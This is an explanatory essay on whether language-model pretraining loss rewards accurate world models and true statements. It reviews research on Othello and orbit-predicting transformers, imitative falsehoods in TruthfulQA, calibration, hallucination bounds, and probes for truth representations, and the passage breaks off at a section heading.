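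*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, meaning that changes in the world correspond to changes in the representation. It can omit details, but not ones that affect what happens later. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later, so a representation that merges them is not a homomorphism. A transformer may merge such boards because it can go back to the full list of moves at each step and compute only what it needs for the next prediction.

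These results are compatible with the success of the probes. Li and colleagues showed that the board can largely be recovered from the activations and affects the predictions, while Vafa and colleagues showed that networks don't consistently use it when they learn something new.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment concerned planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicts where planets will be but not why they move that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

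$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

The team simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and turned the planets' positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token. On solar systems that weren't in the training data, its predicted positions had an *R*² above 0.9999.

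They then fine-tuned it to output forces. Given the true force at 1% of the points for our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each sample of systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible.

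The task is hard partly because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. No predictor could therefore learn that mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the masses do affect the motion, and again got a nonsensical law. Missing information therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, but the test is still demanding because pretraining never rewarded the network for predicting forces.

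Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to representing coordinates as tokens. Neighbouring bins start out as unrelated symbols, like the squares in Othello, and the network couldn't accurately order 7,000 of them. Without a good map of positions, it couldn't calculate distances well, let alone a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead used the coordinates as ordinary numbers, trained the network to minimize the squared error of its predictions, and added noise to the past positions.

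The new networks predicted orbits well, but which world model they learned depended on how many past positions they could use. In networks that could use 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (with an *R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When networks could use two, the probe recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, but not to fit an ellipse directly.

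The networks that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues got Newton's model by removing information that improved prediction. They speculate that only a model based on forces would work in situations very unlike the training data, but such situations contribute nothing to the training loss.

Kepler's model accurately describes the orbits, since the simulated planets really do move in ellipses, but it omits what causes them. The formulas that Vafa and colleagues recovered are worse because they get the force wrong, even though their network predicted orbits almost perfectly.

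### The same text from different worlds

Log loss depends only on the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens. Two language models that assign the same probabilities in every context that occurs therefore receive the same loss, even if one contains an accurate model of the world and the other an inaccurate one.

The coins make this concrete. Suppose there are no coins, only a machine that prints "heads" or "tails". It counts how many more heads than tails it has printed so far, calls this number *d*, and prints "heads" next with a probability of

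$$\frac{0.9\times 9^{d}+0.1}{9^{d}+1}.$$

Suppose that in one world, someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it repeatedly, recording the results as text. The first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10%. In another world there is no coin, and a machine writes the text. At each step, its probability of writing heads is the best forecast for the coins given the sequence so far, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.82 after one head. The two worlds therefore produce every text with the same probability. After one head, a predictor that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first coin is right in the first world and wrong in the second, but its expected loss is the same in both.

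A similar gap can exist inside a single network. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that even a model with the best possible token probabilities can have an internal state that varies in ways its output layer ignores. The loss does not directly limit that variation.

When several world models fit the text equally well, which one a network learns depends on the network itself. In the orbit experiments, it depended on how the network received coordinates and how many past positions it could use. The network's design matters too. Vafa and colleagues trained several designs on text that recorded the steps of an agent moving left and right among five positions in a row. Every design's most probable next step was legal 100% of the time. They then fine-tuned the networks on small tasks and measured whether they gave the same answer for different routes to the same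 position, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and the transformer scored 0.48. Legal steps are a coarser test than the loss, so the designs may not have predicted equally well, but good predictions didn't guarantee that a network would treat different routes to the same position alike.

Exact ties are probably less common for a language model than for a network that predicts only orbits or coin flips. The coins and the machine would have produced different text if some of it had reported which coin the person picked. Ordinary text describes many subjects from several sides. A physics textbook states the law of gravitation, an engineer's report applies it to a bridge, and a table of tides records some of its effects. A model that predicts all three can be wrong about gravity in fewer ways than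 one that predicts only the positions of planets.

If a false world model and an accurate one make different predictions only in rare contexts, the false one's average loss will be only slightly higher. A network with limited capacity may then reduce its loss more by improving slightly on common subjects than by correcting the false model.

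## Does the loss reward truth, or what sources say?

The training data in these experiments was accurate. Othello-GPT trained on legal moves, and the simulated planets were at the positions the tokens encoded. But people sometimes write false things, and a language model has to predict those too.

### A sum over possible worlds

Write *w* for a possible state of the world, and as before *c* for the preceding text and *x* for the next token. The best forecast is then

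$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_w P(w\mid c)\,p(x\mid c,w),$$

where *P*(*w* | *c*) is the probability of state *w* given the text so far, and *p*(*x* | *c*, *w*) is how likely a writer in this context is to produce *x* if *w* is the actual state. This is a basic rule of probability, so it holds for any text.

Truth affects the best forecast of the next word only through its influence on what people write. Suppose a town's bridge is open on 60% of days, and the local newspaper prints a daily notice that begins "The bridge is". The reporter writes "open" on 95% of the days when the bridge is open and, by mistake, on 10% of the days when it is closed. If a model doesn't know the state of the bridge, its best forecast of "open" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61, and it would do better if it could find out. In old hotel brochures, the same words are followed by "open" 99% of the time, whatever the state of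 the bridge today, so the best forecast is 0.99 and finding out about the bridge wouldn't improve it.

*The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) uses the same sum with a broader *w*, which includes the writer's beliefs and goals as well as the facts. A reporter who wrongly thinks the bridge is closed will write "closed". Corielli distinguishes the full process that produces language, *p*(*x* | *c*, *w*), from the text-only law, *p*(*x* | *c*), which averages over everything the text leaves open. A trained model learns a third distribution, which the log loss pulls towards the text-only law. That law matches the full process only where the preceding text settles everything about *w* that affects the next token.

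### Sydney and Canberra

Canberra is the capital of Australia, but many people think it's Sydney. As an invented example, suppose that on casual web pages, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. In encyclopedias, it continues with "Sydney" 2% of the time and "Canberra" 98% of the time. Different forecasts would have these average losses.

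| Probability of "Canberra" | Loss on casual pages (nats) | Loss in encyclopedias (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.611 | 1.187 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.98 | 2.744 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 | 3.227 | 0.102 |

On casual pages, a model that matches how often the writers name each city has the lowest possible loss, 0.61 nats. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 3.23, much higher than the loss from giving each city 0.5. The best forecast favours Sydney even if the model contains perfect information about the capital. *P*(*w* | *c*) is then 1 for the actual world and 0 for every other, which leaves one term in the sum, the share of casual writers who name Sydney even though Canberra is the capital.

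In encyclopedias, predicting the right answer lowers the loss, but only because the writers usually give that answer. Even there, assigning "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 gives a slightly lower loss than 0.99, because the writers make mistakes 2% of the time. A single model can minimise its loss on both kinds of text by giving "Canberra" 0.98 in encyclopedias and 0.30 in the other kind, so telling them apart lowers its loss.

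In this example, a weak model that has not picked up the misconception might split its probability evenly on casual pages, and further training would make it wrongly name Sydney more often.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, looked for this effect in the language models of the time. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the training text. Other false answers occur because the model hasn't learned the text well enough. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. Better prediction should make these errors rarer and imitative falsehoods more common.

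"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of them. A person who could use the internet was truthful on 94% of a sample. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of variants of GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

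The mirror answers also show a weakness of the test. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed, and a small model could score well by giving answers with little content. But the larger models still did worse in a multiple-choice version, which ruled out evasion. Lin and colleagues also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and wrote the other 380 without testing them on that model. The filtering made the test harder for the largest GPT-3 in particular. It doesn't directly explain the decline in GPT-Neo/J, although GPT-Neo/J is a variant of GPT-3 and may share some of its weaknesses. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same wording, so the style of the questions probably didn't cause the decline.

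The prompt significantly affected how truthful GPT-3 was, as one would expect if its predictions depend on the kind of text. But the prompt did not significantly affect the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was only 21% for the best model. The helpful prompt seems to have made GPT-3 assert fewer falsehoods without making it give the right answer more often.

These scores are now out of date. Lin and colleagues also report results for some slightly newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained further on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These did better, but the best was still far below the human score. Kalai and colleagues cite later evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, while base models may still copy errors from their training text. We would expect this if pretraining rewards imitative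 falsehoods and a different objective then removes some of them.

A larger base model might still answer such questions more truthfully than a smaller one trained on the same loss. A list of questions and answers looks a bit like a quiz, and the answers printed in quizzes are usually right. A larger model might be better at picking up on this. The Sydney example implies a decline only in contexts where most writers make the mistake.

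### What base models are calibrated about

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be correct. Pretraining encourages calibration on tokens, but people mostly care about answers, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer but start with different tokens.

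Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues therefore measured whether models were calibrated about the meaning of their answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They had each model answer the same question many times, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities, and used a second language model to reduce every reply to a short answer. If 70% of the replies amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time.

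The team tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Their explanation resembles the argument by Kalai and colleagues that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling some of its probabilities. To do this, a base model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident would have to give less probability to every wording of its most probable answer in all such cases. It would have to adjust its predictions from the first token, before it has settled on a wording. So the network has to carry information about which answers it is likely to give and how often. This is plausible for one-word answers, but less so when a model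 reasons at length first, because its answer then depends on steps it has not yet written.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn, based on the experiments and partial theoretical support.

The result may not be evidence that pretraining rewards accurate belief, even though nobody trained the base models to be calibrated about meanings. The definition of calibration compares a model's answers with reference answers, which the theory treats as the kind of continuations that appear in the training text. For trivia and school mathematics, two of the subjects the team discusses, the reference answers are supposed to be true and most writers presumably get them right, so matching the text is nearly the same as matching the facts.

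Predicting what sources say differs from predicting the truth when a mistake is common. Suppose that, for each of 100 questions, casual writers give the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. A model that matches these writers has 70% confidence in a wrong answer to every question. This confidence is perfectly calibrated to what the writers say, but none of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Good calibration on ordinary trivia therefore depends on the accuracy of what people write about trivia as well as on the training.

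### Right on average, wrong in this case

Even if no writer ever makes a mistake, a perfect predictor of text can be badly wrong about the situation at hand. Corielli shows this with a process that produces only the tokens 0 and 1. In one hidden state, the tokens strictly alternate. In the other, each token is the result of a fair coin flip. Coin flips sometimes alternate for a while by chance, so the text doesn't always reveal the state. If the predictor's probability for the alternating state is *π*, the probability that the next token alternates is

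$$\pi+\tfrac12(1-\pi)=\tfrac12(1+\pi).$$

With *π* = 0.9, this is 0.95. Over all texts that support a *π* of 0.9, the forecast is calibrated, because 90% of those texts come from the alternating state and half of the rest alternate next by chance. But whenever the coin is producing the tokens, the true probability is 0.5 and the predictor still gives 0.95. Its forecast has an entropy of 0.29 bits, while a coin flip has 1 bit. Corielli calls the difference of 0.71 bits a sufficiency gap, because the text is not sufficient to identify the state. More training can't close the gap, since the predictor already makes the best possible use of the text.

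Raising the temperature, a setting used when generating text, flattens the predictor's probabilities and so makes it less confident. A temperature of 2 lowers the 0.95 to 0.81. This is closer to the truth about the coin, but in the alternating state it raises the chance of a wrong token from 5% to 19%. Raising the temperature also adds no information about which state is the actual one.

Evidence from outside the text adds information. Suppose a measurement or a human observer identifies the state correctly with probability *γ*, and reports that it is the coin. In Corielli's model, this makes the coin the more probable state only if *γ* is greater than *π*. A report that is 80% reliable lowers *π* from 0.9 to 0.69, and one that is 95% reliable lowers it to 0.32. Both figures assume the language model has learned what such reports mean. A report written down before the next token is part of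 the context, and using it correctly lowers the loss. Pretraining text contains many such reports, but nobody has written down everything that influenced what people wrote.

### False statements from text without errors

The errors about Sydney come from the writers, but a model would invent birthdays even if every sentence in its training text were true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already linked a calibrated model's rate of such inventions to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, provided no single fact is too probable. That share matters because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a large sample have appeared only once, about 20% of further items will be new.

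The later paper by Kalai and colleagues derives a more general result by comparing the writing of true statements with the recognition of them. Let *V* be the set of plausible statements that are true and *E* the set of those that are false. One can turn a language model into a crude test of truth by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements. Now apply this test to a mixture in which half of the statements come from the distribution of the training text, which contains only truths, and half are falsehoods picked at random. The result is

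$$\text{rate of false statements}\;\ge\;2\times\text{(error rate of the test)}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here *δ* measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the text.

In the proof, twice the test's error rate equals the share of the text it rejects plus the share of falsehoods it accepts.

- Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model's total probability for accepted falsehoods is at least the share of falsehoods that the test accepts.
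- The share of the text that the test rejects is at most *δ* more than the model's total probability for rejected statements. Some of that probability belongs to falsehoods. The rest belongs to truths, and since each of these has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, together they have at most |*V*|/|*E*|.

Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One statement is true and 364 are false. Each date's probability of 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects all of them, including the true one. It is wrong on half of the mixture, and *δ* is zero because the test accepts nothing. The inequality then puts the rate of false statements at no less than 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

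A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a false birthday. If the training text always gives a date, *δ* is 1 for this model, so the inequality does not guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that false statements are inevitable for language models. A system with a database and a calculator, they note, could answer the questions those tools cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. Their argument applies to models that match the training text, as pretraining encourages them to do.

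Matching its training text is a poor way for a model to learn when to admit ignorance. People who don't know someone's birthday rarely write that they don't, so the text contains far more birthdays than admissions of not knowing them. A model that reproduces those proportions will state dates for which it has no evidence.

The theorem about facts that appear once also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, but many real facts follow patterns. A first name, for example, is some evidence of the decade in which a person was born. The guarantee is also weak for small training sets. The theorem starts with the share of training examples that are facts appearing once, then subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of examples, and a small term for the number of possible answers. If that share is 20%, then with a million examples the theorem guarantees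 only that at least about 8% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements are false. With a billion examples, the minimum is about 19%.

Training on more text affects invented birthdays and popular misconceptions differently. A base model should stop inventing someone's birthday once the date has appeared often enough in its training data, but more casual pages about Australia would only reinforce the 70% probability it gives Sydney as the capital.

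### Making truth a separate variable

The sum at the start of this section contains two quantities one might want from a model: the forecast *p*(*x* | *c*) and the probabilities *P*(*w* | *c*) of different states of the world. Pretraining scores only the forecast. Some researchers have proposed training a model to give the state probabilities as well.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with no persistent goals. One part of it would suggest causal theories, expressed as logical statements, and another would use these to answer questions with probabilities. The statements could be about latent variables, which nobody has observed directly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) treats the truth of what people write as a latent variable.

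In their design, a program would first rewrite the training data. If a blogger states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the data would record that the blogger wrote this on a certain date. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would enter as plain facts. To explain why someone wrote X, the system would always have to consider "X is true" as part of the explanation and give it a probability. A user could then ask how likely it is that Sydney is the capital, separately from how likely bloggers are to write that it is.

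The invented example shows how much these answers can differ. As before, casual writers name Sydney 70% of the time if Canberra is the capital. Suppose they would name it 99% of the time if Sydney were the capital, because hardly anyone would then think of Canberra. Each page that names Sydney favours Sydney by a factor of only 0.99/0.70, or 1.41, while each page that names Canberra favours Canberra by a factor of 0.30/0.01, or 30. If the writers made up their minds independently, seven pages for Sydney and three for Canberra favour Canberra by 30³/1.41⁷, or about 2,400 to 1. The system should therefore assign a probability close to 1 to Canberra being the capital, but still predict that the next casual page is more likely to name Sydney.

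This relies on knowing how people would write if the capital were different, but no text comes from a world where it is. A rival theory could hold that Sydney is the capital, that casual writers get it right 70% of the time, and that encyclopedias get it wrong 98% of the time. This theory gives every page the same probability as the true theory does, so the pages alone can't rule it out. Other text makes it implausible, because it has to explain why encyclopedias are usually right about capitals but wrong about this one. More generally, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that facts will tend to be the best explanations, because a single fact can account for what many sources wrote. They say this assumption is unproven and needs testing.

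They also consider the objection that outside mathematics and science, the data would contain few plain facts from which to learn what "X is true" means. They reply that the system would have to use such statements in its explanations everywhere, and that measurements and proofs would supply some direct examples. Sentences that aren't factual, such as "Red is the best color", would remain records of what someone wrote. They acknowledge that they have only partly solved a harder problem, which is that a network might contain information it cannot put into statements. They also specify what the program that rewrites the data must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm.

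Training such a system would directly score some factual statements, namely measurements, computations and proofs. For most claims, though, nobody would observe the variable "X is true". Training could adjust that variable's probability only through its connections to what people wrote and to the recorded facts. The target would be the probability supported by the evidence, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the starting assumptions are bad. If every source repeated the same mistake and no measurement bore on it, the correct probability given that evidence could favour the mistake.

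## When does telling true from false help a model predict text?

A network might learn to represent whether a statement is true if that helped it predict text, even if its training never scored truth separately. There are signs that some networks do this. Several research groups have trained probes that distinguish true statements from false ones using only a language model's activations. A single probe often works on subjects as different as arithmetic and capital cities, although nobody labeled the statements in these models' training text as true or false.

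Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain this with the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. They suggest that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability, which lowers its loss if the writer does make the second claim.

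### Do false statements cluster?

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real text using *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of articles in which every event is labelled as a fact, a possibility or something that did not happen. They kept the 71,274 event mentions with a definite label, from 2,913 articles. Of these mentions, 2.09% were certainly false. If false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. In fact, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often.

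The annotators judged each event only by what the article said about it, without using outside knowledge, so the labels don't measure whether the article's statements are true. In the sentence "Police made no arrests", the arrests count as certainly false, even though the sentence may be true. An article about a cancelled festival will mention several things that didn't happen, and all of its statements may be accurate. The figures therefore show that events reported as not happening tend to cluster. Finding out whether false statements do too would require checking the articles' claims against the facts.

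The hypothesis is still plausible, since careless or dishonest writers presumably make more than one false claim each, but the corpus gives it little support.

### What a model saves by telling them apart

If the hypothesis is right, one can calculate how much a model gains from telling true from false. Suppose every document makes two statements, each pairing a subject, such as "the capital of France", with an attribute, such as "Paris". In a share *r* of the documents, the truthful ones, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are picked at random from a list of *n*. The network has already memorised every subject's correct attribute and must predict the second attribute in a document.

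If the network uses the information about which kind of document it is reading, its loss is 0 in a truthful document and log₂ *n* bits in a random one. (A bit is the unit for logarithms to base 2 and equals 0.693 nats.)

If it ignores the kind of document, its best forecast gives the correct attribute a probability of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* and every other attribute a probability of (1 − *r*)/*n*. The extra (1 − *r*)/*n* for the correct attribute is there because a random pick is sometimes right by chance. If the list is long, this hardly ever happens, and the losses are approximately as follows:

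- In a truthful document, the loss is −log₂ *r* instead of 0.
- In a random document, it is −log₂((1 − *r*)/*n*), which equals log₂ *n* − log₂(1 − *r*), instead of log₂ *n*.

Ignoring the kind of document therefore adds −log₂ *r* to the loss in truthful documents and −log₂(1 − *r*) in random ones. Weighting each by how common those documents are gives an average saving of

$$H(r)=-r\log_2 r-(1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

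This is the binary entropy of *r*, which measures the uncertainty about the kind of document before one has read any of it.

| Share of truthful documents | Bits saved in a truthful document | Bits saved in a random document | Average saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 3.322 | 0.469 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.644 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 9.966 | 0.011 |

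The saving is slightly smaller for a finite list, because a correct attribute may have been picked by chance. With 512 attributes and *r* = 0.99, the saving is 0.0805 bits instead of 0.0808.

The calculation assumes that the network can tell which kind of document it has, but the first statement nearly always reveals this. If its attribute is wrong, the document is certainly random. If it is right, then with the same figures the probability that the document is truthful is

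$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.01/512}=0.99998.$$

Telling true from false doesn't help a model predict text if every document is truthful, since there is nothing to tell apart. A developer who removed every false statement from the training data would therefore also remove this reason for a model to make the distinction. It also doesn't help if errors occur independently, because one false statement would then be no evidence about whether the next is false.

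Real documents are also rarely all true or all random. Taken at face value, the figures from the articles imply that a mention is false about 4.3% of the time if another mention in the same article is false, and 2.0% of the time if the other is true. Knowing whether one mention is true would then save only about 0.0003 bits in predicting whether another is true. A model could combine evidence from many statements, but each would contribute far less than in the idealised documents.

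### How a small network does it

Ravfogel and colleagues built a transformer simple enough to analyse by hand, with a single layer, and trained it on documents of this kind. It learned to compare the text with what it had memorised. Write *g*(*x*) for the correct attribute of subject *x*, and *g*⁻¹(*y*) for the subject whose correct attribute is *y*. After the network has read *x* and *y*, its activations contain a sum that in simplified form is

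$$\underbrace{u_{g(x)}-e_x}_{\text{from the subject}}\;+\;\underbrace{e_{g^{-1}(y)}-u_y}_{\text{from the attribute}}.$$

Each *e* and *u* is a vector of length 1 that stands for one subject or attribute, and all of them are at right angles to one another. If *y* is the correct attribute, *u*<sub>*g*(*x*)</sub> equals *u*<sub>*y*</sub> and *e*<sub>*g*⁻¹(*y*)</sub> equals *e*<sub>*x*</sub>, so the sum is zero. If *y* is wrong, four different vectors are left, so the sum has length 2.

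The next step, called normalisation, rescales all the activations together to a fixed length. The vectors left over after a wrong attribute take up part of that length, which shrinks everything else, including the score of the correct attribute for the second subject. The network therefore makes a confident prediction after a true statement and a less confident one after a false statement. The team also proved that a linear classifier can separate the two cases in this network with normalisation but not without it.

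They then trained a version in which every part could change, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a truthful share of 0.99. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 documents, the network had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of truthful documents. It was just as confident in random documents, where it shouldn't have been. After about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million documents, a linear probe suddenly became able to tell the two kinds of document apart. At roughly the same time, the network lowered the probability it gave to correct attributes in random documents.

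The delay makes sense because the network can't recognise a wrong attribute before it has learned the right one. Telling true documents from false ones also helps little at first. While the network is still learning facts, each one it memorises lowers its loss in 99% of the documents that mention it, but telling the documents apart mostly helps in the remaining 1%.

When 99.9% of documents were truthful, the distinction still appeared, but later. When every document was truthful, the fully trainable network never learned it, as expected from the calculation. The hand-analysed version did learn it from truthful documents alone, because its design forced it to mix in information from the first statement. A network that can adjust which parts of the text it uses learns to ignore that statement when it is never useful.

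The team repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a set of simple facts such as which language someone speaks. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same type, and again grouped true sentences with true ones and false with false. Small transformers with a more ordinary design went through the same stages, and by the end a probe could separate true from false almost perfectly. But each network trained on only one type of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that the distinction carries over from languages to birthplaces, for example. It also can't show that ordinary text is clustered enough to have the same effect, because the researchers built the clustering into the data.

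### Larger models

Some evidence comes from existing models trained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, to complete sentences about which language someone speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences of the same type than after two true ones.

They also computed the average activations for true sentences and for false ones, and added three times the difference between the two averages to the activations in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, which suggests that Llama-3-8B uses something close to the distinction between true and false.

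The model could be responding to something narrower than falsehood. Two sentences that state the wrong language for French speakers are also evidence that, in this text, a person's name doesn't predict the language stated for them. A model could become less confident for that reason without classifying either sentence as false.

The team also tested versions of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on web text, saved at different points in its training. They gave each version a series of factual statements in which those before the last were either all true or all false. The table below gives some of the results. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the final word. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true context above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

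| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra entropy after false statements | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

All three figures rise, but without the sudden jump seen in the small network, and the probe improves while the model is still memorising facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because Pythia's training introduces new facts throughout. They found no evidence that normalisation produces the distinction in Pythia, as it does in the small network, and say other mechanisms are probably involved. Still, ordinary pretraining on web text made this model less certain after false statements, as expected if false statements cluster. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the event labels are.

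### Frequent statements and true ones

In the idealised documents, the correct attribute of a subject is the one that most often follows it. Treating the most frequent attribute as the correct one does no harm there because the errors are random. With 512 attributes, any particular wrong one follows a subject in about 1 document in 50,000, while the right one follows it in about 99 in 100.

In real text, the same false claim often appears many times. Suppose "Sydney" follows "The capital of Australia is" more often than "Canberra" does in a network's training text. If the network compares statements with its most frequent association, as the small transformer does, it will treat "Canberra" as the mismatch and become less confident about correct attributes after reading an encyclopedia that correctly names the capital. Ravfogel and colleagues describe what probes find in language models as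 a simple notion of truth, namely consistency with most of the training data, and they acknowledge that real false claims are not random. A larger network might store the claims about Australia from different kinds of text separately, but it would then represent more than one frequent answer, and the comparison alone wouldn't determine which is true.

Telling true documents from false ones also helps the network predict falsehoods. When 99% of documents are truthful, 82% of the average reduction in loss comes from the other 1%, where the network does better by giving less probability to the correct attribute. The better it recognises a false document, the more probability it moves from truths to falsehoods. Similarly, a model that has just read that the moon landing was faked lowers its loss by giving more probability to "flat" as a description of the Earth.

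Under these conditions, training therefore selects for the ability to tell true from false, but only because it helps predict what the writer will say next. The same training that improves this ability also makes the model's output less factually accurate after a false statement.

### Truthful and untruthful authors

A model that can tell who is writing could also predict whether a statement will be true without checking any earlier statements. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that pretraining teaches models to recognise groups of authors, which they call personas. For example, the BBC and the *New York Times* share many beliefs and a formal style, so a model might learn to treat them as one kind of source. No single source is right about everything, but a truthful persona would let a model connect a source that is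 reliable about vaccines with another that is reliable about history.

The two accounts are compatible, since both depend on truthfulness being consistent within a source, but they differ in the clues available to the model. In Joshi and colleagues' account, the model can identify reliable sources by their style. The idealised documents of Ravfogel and colleagues have no style, so the network has to compare each statement with what it has memorised.

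Joshi and colleagues tested their idea with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. Using only Alpaca's activations on the question, a linear probe could partly predict whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of truthful answers it finds with how often it is right when it predicts one, reached about 65%, and it beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories. The activations came before the answer, so they couldn't reflect whether that answer was true. The team suggests that they reflected the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

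The researchers next fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on the rest. According to an automated judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Learning a fact about blood types doesn't help answer a question about the climate, so the model can't simply have learned the facts it needed. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions produced about the same improvement, while fine-tuning on two sets of ordinary questions produced none. These results are consistent with the idea that Alpaca could already answer as a truthful source would, and that fine-tuning made it do so more often.

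The result also fits a less interesting explanation. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and as the team notes, "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, human judges rated 54% of answers truthful before truthful fine-tuning and 59% after. Each figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the increase could be due to chance. Untruthful fine-tuning clearly lowered the share, to 31%.

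To control what the sources had in common, Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers on invented arithmetic written by simulated authors. Each operation had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. Two authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operation, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In a second version, each author was truthful about different operations, so there was no generally truthful group. A probe trained on half of the operations could predict whether the network's answers to the other half would be truthful, but it did worse in the second version.

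These transformers had learned which authors agree with one another, which is different from learning which are right. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the first version would turn the truthful pair into the untruthful pair and leave the same kind of training data. Nothing in the equations favours either group, and the researchers' labels determine which one the probe classifies as truthful.

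### What probes for truth detect

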